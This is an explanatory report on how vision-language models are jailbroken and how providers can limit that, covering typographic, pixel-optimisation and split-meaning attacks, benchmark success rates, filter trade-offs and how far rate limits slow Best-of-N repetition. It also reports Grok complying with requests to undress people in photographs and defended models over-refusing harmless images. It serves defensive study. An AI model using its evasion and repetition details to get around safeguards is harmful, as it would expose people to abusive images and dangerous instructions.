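# How providers of vision-language models can limit jailbreak misuse: rate limits, access rules, watermarks and safety disclosure

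## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and what can a provider control?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some products built on VLMs also produce images. People use these tools to read charts, describe photographs, answer questions about documents and edit pictures. The company that runs the model and decides who may use it is the provider. It offers the model through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. Providers forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or sexual images of real people. They train their models to refuse such requests and add other safeguards.

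A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A multimodal jailbreak uses an image, alone or combined with text. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft jailbreak benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, uses the word only for input that comes from the user. It treats jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection, in which the harmful instructions may also come from outside, such as from an image that the model retrieves during a task. Providers need this distinction when deciding whether to suspend an account, because the account holder is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim when the instructions came from outside.

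The same authors quote a coming revision of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology: "Jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely". The revision adds that their frequency and the damage they do can be reduced.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into the kind that the language model takes as input. The language model, already trained on text, represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, and it processes the image and word vectors in a single sequence.

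*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train the connection. They show the system many images with captions and adjust the projector to minimise −log P(caption | projected image), so that the language model gives the correct caption a high probability. The encoder and the language model stay frozen during this stage. In a later stage, developers adjust all three parts using questions and instructions about images.

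The caption objective does not cover safety. The language model learned to refuse from text, and the projector may produce vectors unlike any in that training. Yang and colleagues report that even a blank or irrelevant image can lead a VLM to answer a harmful request that its language model would refuse in text alone. They measured the distance between image and text representations in several open models and compared it with each model's unsafe rate, the share of 750 harmful prompts, each paired with a matching picture, that drew a harmful answer. Models with a larger distance tended to have higher unsafe rates, with a correlation of 0.71. In one version of LLaVA, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another.

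A correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence. The second experiment is more persuasive. Without using any safety examples, the researchers added a term to the projector's training that penalises the distance, which cut unsafe answers from LLaVA 1.5 by up to 16.3%. However, all of their models were small, and old by the standards of 2026. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes some newer designs that handle images and text in one network from the start. The weakness may take another form in those designs.

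If *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) is right, scale alone is unlikely to remove the mismatch between image and text representations. Pictures and sentences hold different information, so two images can be similar while their descriptions differ. The paper presents evidence that no linear map aligns existing image and text representations. This result bears only indirectly on jailbreaks, because the paper covers VLM errors in general and LLaVA's projector is a small nonlinear network. Still, a provider has little reason to assume that a good safety record on text carries over to images.

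### Forbidden text and forbidden pictures

An attacker may use an image to get forbidden text from a model, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker may instead want a picture, such as a fake news photograph or a sexual image made from an ordinary photo of a real person. The systems that produce pictures often differ from those that answer in text. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by text or an image. Some products put a language model in front of a separate image generator, and others use one network for both text and images.

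A provider has different options for the two kinds of misuse. A fake photograph does harm by circulating, so a hidden mark in the file may still be useful after the safeguards have failed. A mark is probably less useful for harmful instructions, because a reader can retype them in other words and the harm comes from what the reader does with them. Pictures are also harder to judge, because the same edit can be harmless on a cartoon figure and abusive on a photo of a classmate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, names more convincing deepfakes as the main new risk of the company's image model. OpenAI checks the uploaded photo and the prompt together for malicious edits.

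Multimodal attacks fall into a few broad families:

- Typographic attacks place the forbidden request inside the picture as writing, where a check of the typed text alone will miss it.
- Optimisation attacks alter the pixels of an ordinary image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a harmful answer becomes more likely.
- Split-meaning attacks divide the request between image and text so that each looks harmless alone.
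- Stepwise edits approach a forbidden picture through a series of changes, each of which might pass by itself.

Splitting a harmful meaning between an image and text takes no technical skill and can happen innocently. One of Goel and colleagues' test items pairs a photo of a bleach container with a question about whether to drink it, and neither is hazardous alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, locate this risk in fusion, the stage at which a model combines information from each input. They conclude that people designing defences can no longer assume which input carries the problem. A provider that checks text and images separately will therefore miss some harmful combinations. Catching stepwise edits also requires comparing several requests over time.

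### Black-box access and open weights

A customer of a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the numbers inside the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model and can calculate how each change to an image alters the answer. Li and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where they have white-box access and the original developer's quotas, filters and logs do not apply. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among its members, who are leading AI developers.

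Keeping a model closed helps less than the definitions suggest. Many VLMs use a vision encoder from the publicly available CLIP family, so an attacker may know part of an otherwise secret system. An attack image developed on one model sometimes also works on another. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can still revise each attempt based on the last answer. This takes repeated queries, which a provider can count and cap, so the number of attempts an attack needs matters to the provider as much as its success rate.

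### From login to published output

Suppose a customer logs in, uploads a photo, asks for an edit and posts the result online. The provider can act at eight points along the way. A control prevents misuse if it stops the output from reaching the user, and slows misuse if it adds time or cost. It traces misuse if it helps someone later find out where an output came from, and informs if it gives outsiders knowledge they can act on.

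| Control point | What the provider can do there | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Check who the customer is, reserve some features for certain customers, close accounts | Prevents use by people it keeps out; slows those who return under another name |
| Quota | Cap requests, images or tokens in a given time (a rate limit) | Slows |
| Input filter | Run a separate classifier on the text and the image before the model answers | Prevents |
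| Model | Leave harmful material out of the training data, train the model to refuse | Prevents |
| Output filter | Run a classifier on the answer or picture before the user sees it | Prevents |
| Log | Keep records of requests and search them for patterns | Traces; prevents further misuse if it leads to a suspension |
| Watermark and provenance metadata | Hide a detectable signal in the picture, attach a signed record of its origin | Traces |
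| Public report | Publish tests, weaknesses and incidents | Informs |

OpenAI's image product combines several of these controls. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against the company's policy and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about both text and images, then checks all inputs to the image model and the finished image, and can block either. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also search past conversations for continuing misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find. The images carry metadata in the industry format C2PA and an invisible watermark, SynthID, from Google DeepMind.

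The system card is the public report. The safeguards it describes do not include a rate limit or an identity check. The company has since added a card for the next version, Images 2.6, to its *Deployment safety* page, so details of the arrangement may have changed.

OpenAI also published figures on how often each layer stops forbidden images. It ran prompts designed to produce such images through the whole system. Of the sexual prompts, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture from the main version of the model, and moderation blocked another 89.1%. Of the political prompts, 90.4% ended in a harmless picture and moderation blocked 9.2%. Overall, about one prompt in a hundred produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The product therefore relies on its filters far more for sexual content than for political content. Because the figures come from a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI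 wrote, they don't measure how much abuse occurs in normal use.

Providers can build filters in several ways, and the choice is largely about cost. Frontier Model Forum describes three main types:

- A general language model with a written instruction to look for harm is quick to set up, but adds computing cost and delay to every request.
- A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to develop and is usually cheaper to run.
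- A linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, costs least of all, but generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

A stricter filter catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests it wrongly flags. The Forum describes this trade-off for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, but it applies to any filter, including one for faked photographs.

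On the largest services, even a low error rate produces many errors. Users create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand legitimate images would stop roughly 4 million a week. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow and can look only at the small share that automated systems pass on to them. Their work also exposes private conversations to strangers. A provider that keeps logs can find patterns that its live filters missed, but it then stores material that customers may not want anyone to keep.

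### Jailbreaks and plain compliance

Some harmful output involves no jailbreak, because the user asks openly and the model complies. News reports often call this a jailbreak too, but a provider needs to know whether the user bypassed the model's safeguards or simply asked.

Goel and colleagues tested five open-weight VLMs on 400 prompts, each a short question or statement with a picture, first unmodified and then with two attack tactics applied. A language model judged that about 17% of the answers to the unmodified prompts broke the safety rules, compared with about 42% under attack. The researchers call this difference of 25 percentage points the resilience gap.

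The effect of the attacks varied by subject, which the averages don't show. On violent crime, 26% of the plain prompts drew a violating answer, and the attacks added about 14 points. On suicide and self-harm, the plain figure was only 7%, and the attacks added 30 points. The models had apparently learned a rule about self-harm that the attacks could get around, while many of their failures on violent crime occurred without any attack. These numbers are provisional because one of the two tactics succeeded every time against one model and never against another, so a different choice of attacks could have produced a very different gap.

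When a model complies with plainly worded harmful requests, the fault lies in the provider's policy, the model's training or the decision to release the feature. Searching for signs of attack will find little because users are asking directly for what they want, and a rate limit would only reduce the amount of harm. The provider has to change the policy, retrain the model or withdraw the feature, as critics demanded of xAI in January 2026 after its chatbot Grok edited photographs to undress people at users' direct request.

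A jailbreak defeats a rule that the provider already has. More refusal training may help, but it can also make the model refuse legitimate questions, such as medical ones. Filters that work separately from the model can catch what it lets through. Because many attacks need several tries, it also helps to limit attempts and monitor accounts that keep trying. An output filter can help whether the user jailbroke the model or simply asked, because it checks the finished picture regardless of how the request was worded, but only if the provider's policy forbids that picture.

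## How often do multimodal jailbreaks get past today's safeguards?

Published success rates for multimodal jailbreaks range from almost zero to more than 95%. Models differ, but much of the range comes from how researchers test them. They choose different requests, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges, so readers usually cannot compare figures from different papers directly.

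### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, a comparison of attacks and defences on open VLMs, define it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ I(answer i)

where N is the number of requests and I equals 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise.

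The choice of requests affects an attack's measured success rate because models answer some harmful requests without any attack. In *IDEATOR*, Wang, Li and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4, an early open-weight VLM, and it answered 35 of them without an attack. Their attack raised the rate to 94%, but that figure alone overstates the attack's effect because it includes failures that were already there.

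The number of attempts can matter even more. In IDEATOR, one VLM composes image-text pairs to attack another VLM and revises them after each answer. Against the same target and with the same requests, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with one attempt per request, 85% with seven different approaches each tried once, and 94% with up to three rounds of each approach, or at most 21 attempts. This difference matters to a provider that caps attempts, but a report that gives only one success rate leaves it out.

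Then someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Weng and colleagues ran six attacks on six open VLMs, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The language model GPT-4 and a classifier supplied with HarmBench each scored every answer. The table gives average success rates across the six models.

| Attack | How the image works | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
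| FigStep | Writing in the picture | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Related picture plus writing | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| Hades | Related picture, writing and altered pixels | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| VisualAdv (strongest version) | Optimised pixels | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| ImgJP | Optimised pixels | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM | Pixels adjusted through repeated queries | 42.3% | 38.1% |

GPT-4 and the classifier give roughly similar success rates for attacks that only alter pixels. For the other attacks, the GPT-4 success count is about twice as high. The top-ranked attack also differs, with Hades first under GPT-4 and ImgJP first under the classifier. Weng and colleagues suspect that the attacked models often describe a picture's harmful content without answering the request. GPT-4 labels such descriptions as harmful, while the classifier may not.

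Many papers use a cheaper judge, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" that usually mark a refusal. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, compared this method with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Most of the values were close to zero or negative.

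Guo and colleagues then showed how easily a keyword search for refusals fails. They instructed three models to answer each question and add an apology afterwards. The measured success rate on FigStep fell almost to zero, which made the models look safe. On a test of harmless questions, one of the three apologised every time while its accuracy dropped only slightly. A keyword search can also make a model look less safe than it is. When they used Qwen2.5, a language model, to screen requests, its measured failure rate on one dataset rose from 11.1% to 79.9% after they gave it captions of the images. They read the answers and found that the model was often refusing in words that were not on the keyword list.

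A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to follow the attack. InstructBLIP looked robust against FigStep in Weng and colleagues' tests because it only repeated the text in the image. MiniGPT-4 treated the task as a request to draw something and responded with an apology for being unable to do so. A provider that upgrades such a model may find that attacks succeed more often as the model gets better at reading text in images.

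### VLJailbreakBench, a snapshot from early 2025

Wang and colleagues used their automated attack to build VLJailbreakBench, a benchmark of 3,654 image-and-text attacks based on 916 harmful requests in 12 subject areas. It has an easier base set and a harder challenge set. They ran the challenge set on 11 VLMs, using the commercial versions current in February 2025.

| Model | Average success rate | Range across the 12 subjects |
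|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 72.21% | 55–82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.44% | 54–81% |
| Qwen2-VL (open) | 71.40% | 55–89% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (open) | 68.70% | 52–81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.84% | 35–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.94% | 43–82% |
| MiniGPT-v2 (open) | 55.25% | 44–64% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (open) | 50.22% | 38–68% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision (open) | 47.95% | 29–61% |
| GPT-4o | 46.31% | 31–64% |
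| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.65% | 11–28% |

Closed models were no safer as a group than open ones, and the gap between the best and worst closed models was larger than any gap between the two groups. Providers' choices about training and safeguards therefore seem to have mattered a good deal. Seven of the eleven models were weakest on political sensitivity. A provider worried mainly about weapons or sexual images should look at those subjects separately, because the average mixes them with health advice and political opinion.

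The percentages don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. To build the challenge set, the researchers let Google's Gemini models attack GPT-4o Mini and kept only the attacks that worked. This selection explains why GPT-4o Mini has the highest rate, and it probably also inflates the rate for GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. But nobody adapted the attacks to the other ten models, and each sample counts as one attempt. An attacker who revised the input after each refusal, or tried several samples for the same request, would succeed at least as often as the rates in the table.

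The choice of judge is also a problem, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped refine the attacks, was one of the 11 models tested, and graded all the answers, including its own. Human reviewers judged the earlier experiments on MiniGPT-4. Because judges can disagree widely, small differences in the table mean little, though the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models is probably too large to be an artefact of grading. All the figures are now dated and don't directly measure the models of late 2026.

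### Which attacks carry over to a closed model?

An attacker cannot optimise an image's pixels directly against a closed model, but could develop the image on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images to make harmful answers as probable as possible, then tried them on models not used in the optimisation. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against but almost never on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

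The researchers then looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They took models that had started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image optimised on the first model raised the other models' share of harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The share on the first model itself was about 87.5%. Images also transferred partly between successive stages of one model's training, but lost their effect as training continued. They did not transfer between two otherwise identical models that had gone through different training procedures. Attacks optimised on larger groups of models that closely resembled the target worked better.

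The images are much less likely to transfer to a closed provider's model if no close relative of that model is public. A company that builds its product on a lightly adapted open-weight VLM may not have this protection, because attackers can download the original model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible, only that serious efforts mostly failed.

Weng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since several images they optimised on one model scored well on another. However, they did not subtract the harmful answers that the models would have given to the plain requests. Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence on transfer is stronger because they compared each optimised image with its starting image.

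Attacks that work through the meaning of the image and text transfer much more easily between models. Wang and colleagues reused inputs they developed on MiniGPT-4 and got success rates of 82% on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon. Plain requests succeeded 7%, 12% and 16% of the time on those models. Chameleon has a different architecture from the others, so the attack cannot have depended on a shared projector or encoder. An input filter that checks only for unusual pixels would miss these attacks because the images are ordinary output from an image generator.

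### Image generators in 2026

Image-generation jailbreaks can also transfer between companies' models. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard found that a simple prompt that had produced sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The security company Malwarebytes notes that OpenAI's checks before and after generation had not stopped the prompt in ChatGPT.

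In October 2026, researchers at White Circle reported a method that fairly consistently gets recent OpenAI and Google image generators to produce nude images, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) adds that newer models may be more vulnerable.

These reports don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, in which about 1% of forbidden prompts produced a forbidden picture. OpenAI averaged over a fixed set of prompts, while the outside researchers searched for a prompt that works, as an attacker would. Prompts found this way could succeed far more often than the 1% average, and other people can copy them. OpenAI also says that the core safeguards of Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions, so a weakness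 in the shared part could persist in the new version.

### How a filter examines a picture

Unlike a text filter, which can check the words directly, an image filter has to convert the picture into something it can classify. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

The simplest safeguard is to screen requests with a text-only language model. In Guo and colleagues' version, this model judges the typed instruction, sometimes along with a caption of the image written by a VLM, and only requests that pass go on to the main model. The method can use existing text safeguards without retraining, but its information about the image is only as good as the caption. Adding captions cut a small Llama model's failure rate on images containing harmful text from 77.7% to 38.3%, but a larger Llama model's rate fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%.

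Other filters alter the input and measure the effect. JailGuard randomly rotates the image several times, collects an answer to each version and flags the input if the answers differ too much. CIDER removes noise from the image in 350 small steps and measures how far the image's meaning shifts relative to the text. An attack that depends on finely tuned pixels should shift more than an ordinary photo. CIDER therefore suits optimised images but is unlikely to flag a clean picture of written instructions.

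A filter can also examine the activations, the numbers that a VLM computes internally as it processes an input. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, run the image and text through an open VLM once, without generating an answer. At each of several layers they compare the activations with those of about 65,000 stored examples, of which some 20,000 are malicious. The score at one layer is

score = malicious examples among the k nearest ÷ k

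and the filter averages these scores across the layers and blocks the input if the result reaches a threshold.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained without examples of attacks. A small classifier at each layer of the model estimates the probability that an input is unsafe, and these estimates together form the input's profile. A second network learns to compress and rebuild the profiles of harmless inputs. It rebuilds unfamiliar profiles badly, so the filter flags an input when the squared distance between the rebuilt profile and the original is large. Because the filter learns what harmless inputs look like, it may catch kinds of attack invented after its training.

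Both methods rely on activations that still separate harmful from harmless inputs when an image is present. Guo and colleagues doubted that they do. In their plots, harmful and harmless requests formed distinct groups when the models processed text alone, but largely overlapped when an image was added. Liang and colleagues, however, could tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy from the fourth layer onwards.

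The experiments differ in two ways that may explain the conflict. Guo and colleagues paired the same images with harmful and harmless instructions. Liang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless inputs from different datasets, so the inputs also differed in subject, which made them easier to tell apart. Guo and colleagues also averaged the activations over every word and image position. When Azov and colleagues tried averaging, their filter blocked more than 80% of harmless text inputs, and reading only the last position worked much better. The activations probably do contain the information needed to separate harmful from harmless inputs, but averaging can obscure it.

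### Missed attacks, false positives and delay

Azov and colleagues compared their filter, SALLIE, with several others on the same test inputs, covering jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and in images. They also used two commercial models, with no special training, as judges. SALLIE appears twice in the comparison because it can run on different open VLMs.

| Filter | Text jailbreaks missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | Harmless image inputs blocked |
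|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 7% | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 4% | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 12% | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| HiddenDetect (activations) | 17% | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20% | 24% | 32% | 0% |

The commercial judges caught nearly all the jailbreaks in text but missed about a third of those in images. That gap is the clearest sign that a provider cannot assume a filter will work as well on images as on text. The evidence is narrow, though, because all the image jailbreaks in the test came from FigStep, which puts writing in a picture. SALLIE's perfect detection on Phi-3.5 therefore does not show whether it would catch jailbreaks that use optimised images or split meanings.

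It also came with a false positive rate of 11%, or one harmless image input in nine, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs in their validation data. On the Gemma-3 version, the same limit for text led to a false positive rate of 6%. The test inputs came from different datasets than the validation inputs, much as a provider's real traffic differs from its test data. Recalibrating only the threshold, while keeping settings shared with another model, gave the Phi-3.5 version almost perfect results on images with no false positives. Such a filter can therefore work well, but a provider would need to recheck it whenever the model or its users' habits change.

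When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most blocked uploads are harmless. If one upload in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a filter with GPT-4.1 Mini's error rates would block about 30 harmless uploads for every jailbreak it caught. This is one reason to send flagged requests to a slower second check instead of closing the account immediately.

Liang and colleagues report much better results, but they use a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five attacks, including optimised images, their filter scored 0.9999 on each of three VLMs. When the researchers kept the same attacks but replaced the harmless inputs with questions from another benchmark, the averages fell to between 0.968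 and 0.982, and the result for one attack on one model fell to 0.891. The choice of harmless inputs can therefore determine whether a filter appears perfect.

AUROC also covers every threshold, including ones that no provider could use. HiddenDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.87 on one model in Liang and colleagues' tests, but it missed every image jailbreak at the strict threshold that Azov and colleagues set. Liang and colleagues also found that most of the rival filters caught very few attacks when they allowed only 1% false positives. A provider should ask what share of attacks a filter catches at a false positive rate the provider can accept.

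Nobody has shown how well these filters work against an attacker who knows about them. Liang and colleagues describe attacks that deliberately manipulate the activations as an open problem. The White Circle and Mindgard findings suggest that people look for ways around deployed safeguards.

Defenses vary widely in how much time they add. JailGuard, which generates eight answers for each input, took about 13 seconds in Azov and colleagues' tests and 15 to 21 seconds in Liang and colleagues'. CIDER took 0.75 to 1.4 seconds, and Liang and colleagues' own filter took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds. SALLIE took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for a long text and 0.5 to 2 seconds for an image, excluding the time to encode the image. These timings come from different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful. A 13-second delay would be too long in a chat, but users might not notice half a second if they are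 already waiting for a picture. A provider that reads activations from its own model could save part of that time, since the model has to process the input anyway.

Filters can also make the product less useful. Weng and colleagues scored each model on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image tasks such as reading text and doing arithmetic, before and after adding a defence. Two filters, JailGuard and CIDER, cut Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.25 and 0.29 respectively, presumably because they flagged many ordinary questions as attacks. With extra safety training on a dataset called VLGuard instead, the score was 0.50. That training took less than two hours per model on two graphics processors.

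### Why attack and defence both look easy

Guo and colleagues found it odd that simple attacks succeed against most VLMs on the standard benchmarks, yet simple defences stop almost all of the same attacks. If the attacks exploited a deep weakness, such simple defences should not be enough. The six models they list had attack success rates of 60% to 87% on MM-SafetyBench. VLGuard training cut the rate for a LLaVA model from 90.4% to zero on FigStep, and adding a defensive instruction to the prompt cut the rate for CogVLM from 85.2% to zero.

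Part of their explanation is that the defended models refuse too much. A model that refuses anything resembling a benchmark item will score very well on that benchmark. When the researchers asked the models to describe harmless pictures from a safety dataset, those with VLGuard training or a defensive prompt often declined. These models also refused many text questions from which the harmful content had been removed.

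The harmful requests in these benchmarks may also be too easy to recognise. Guo and colleagues gave language models only the typed instructions, without the pictures. A small Llama model let through 0.7% of the harmful requests in one dataset, and a larger one, prompted with the kind of harm to look for, let through 2.8% in FigStep. Much of the harm in those datasets was evidently visible in the text, so a defence could pass without understanding the images. The same method did far worse on datasets where the meaning depends on image and text together, although the researchers thought some of the items it let through there posed hardly any risk, despite being labelled harmful.

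Their argument that defence only looks easy is convincing for the older benchmarks and for the LLaVA models used in so much of this research, but less so elsewhere. In Weng and colleagues' tests, VLGuard training stopped every attack on two LLaVA models but only reduced the share of FigStep requests that Qwen-VL answered from 42% to 33%. None of the four defences worked well on all the models.

The two groups also disagree about how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness. Weng and colleagues found almost no loss on MM-Vet, which contains general questions, whereas Guo and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless inputs that closely resembled the attacks. Both can be right because they tested different inputs. A holiday photo app would mostly receive general questions. A service used by doctors, news photographers or content moderators would receive many more harmless inputs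 that resemble attacks, so its provider should measure refusals on such inputs before switching a filter on.

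## Do rate limits stop attackers or only slow them?

A rate limit slows an attack that needs hundreds of attempts, but it hardly affects one that works within the first few. An attacker with many accounts can also make the attempts in parallel, which removes much of the delay.

### How providers set limits

Providers usually cap several things at once. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, lists caps on requests, images and tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input and output). Some caps apply per minute and others per day. A customer who reaches any one of them has to wait.

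How an allowance refills also affects how quickly a customer can use it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously, so a cap of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second. Google resets its daily cap on Gemini API requests at midnight Pacific time, so a customer can use a whole day's requests in a burst. OpenAI and Anthropic also slow customers whose traffic rises sharply, even when those customers are below their caps.

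The provider has to decide which requests count towards the same limit. OpenAI and Anthropic count by organisation, and Google counts by project, so creating more access keys for the same project doesn't increase the allowance. A cap per payment method would combine the requests from all accounts paid for with the same card. None of the three companies lists such a cap, although Google sets a project's rate-limit level partly by how much its billing account has spent.

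When a company builds an app on an API, all the app's users share one rate limit, and the provider may see thousands of people as a single customer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to cap each user's usage and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap.

The table shows some published limits. The image generation figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* and the ChatGPT figures from OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*.

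| Service | What the limit counts | Lowest listed level | Highest listed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, Astra, Sol and Terra models | Requests | 5,000 a minute | 15,000 a minute |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable 5.2 | Requests | 4,000 a minute | 13,000 a minute |
| OpenAI API, GPT-Image-2 | Images generated | 20 a minute | 250 a minute |
| ChatGPT (June 2026) | Files and images uploaded | 3 a day (free) | 80 every 3 hours |
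| Gemini app (April 2026, since replaced) | Images generated or edited | 20 a day (free) | 1,000 a day |

The API limits suit businesses that serve many users. After buying $5 of credit, an OpenAI customer can make 5,000 requests and use a million tokens a minute, up to $500 of use a month. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists limits of 5 to 250 images a minute for a newer image model. Anthropic starts some new customers below the limits in the table, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Google shows most exact figures only in each customer's dashboard, but it publishes a spending cap of $10 every ten minutes for the lowest paid level.

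Consumer apps have much tighter limits on images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* describes everyday text messages as unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse, but lists separate limits for uploading and creating images. Google has replaced the daily image counts in the Gemini app with an allowance of computing power, which refreshes every five hours up to a weekly maximum. Generating images uses up the allowance faster than generating text. This kind of limit depends on how much computing a request uses, which may have little to do with how dangerous the request is. A short refusal probably uses less computing than a full answer, so failed attack attempts could use up the allowance slowly.

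All three companies give preventing abuse as one reason for their API limits, alongside fairness and server load. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the API to overload it, which does not involve a jailbreak. The companies publish their limits without estimating how much misuse the limits prevent.

### How success grows with attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how far an attacker can get through repetition. Best-of-N sampling sends the same forbidden request up to N times, randomly changing how it is presented, until one version gets a harmful answer. It needs only black-box access. For the image tests, the researchers wrote each request into a picture and varied the picture's appearance. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and tried each one up to 7,200 times on each of six VLMs. Reviewers checked every answer that an automated judge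 had flagged as harmful.

| Model | Requests that drew a harmful answer within 7,200 image attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

These models are old, and the researchers had switched off the Gemini API's optional safety filter, so a provider can't infer much about a current product from the percentages. The way success grew with more attempts is still informative. That growth depended on random variation between attempts. When the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same plain picture of each request 500 times, they got no harmful answers.

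In the text version of the attack, 53% to 71% of the jailbreaks that worked on Claude and GPT models within 10,000 attempts had worked within the first 100. On the Gemini models, the share was 22% to 30%. Running the text attack on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests, so price was no real obstacle.

Attackers can also combine repetition with another jailbreak technique, which raised the success rate of image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32% to 70%. On that model and GPT-4o, the combined attack needed about one-eighteenth as many image attempts to match the final success rate of repetition alone, so an attack that took 7,200 attempts would take about 400.

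Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of their results:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of image attacks at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 6.3 percentage points.

### What a cap does to an attacker's chances

The calculations below are illustrative. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

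P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With a cap of 100 attempts a day, this takes 7 days on one account, or about 8 hours on 20 accounts if the allowance refills steadily. If each attempt has a 20% chance, four attempts give a 59% chance of at least one success. A limit low enough to prevent four attempts would make the product almost useless.

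Under the published limits, 693 attempts would take 231 days on a free ChatGPT account if each needs a new upload, but about a day at the higher upload cap. Generating 693 images through OpenAI's API would take 35 minutes at the lowest level for GPT-Image-2. Sending 693 image questions to a VLM through OpenAI's or Anthropic's API would take a few minutes at most. A strict cap in an app therefore gives little protection if the same model is available through an API with a loose cap.

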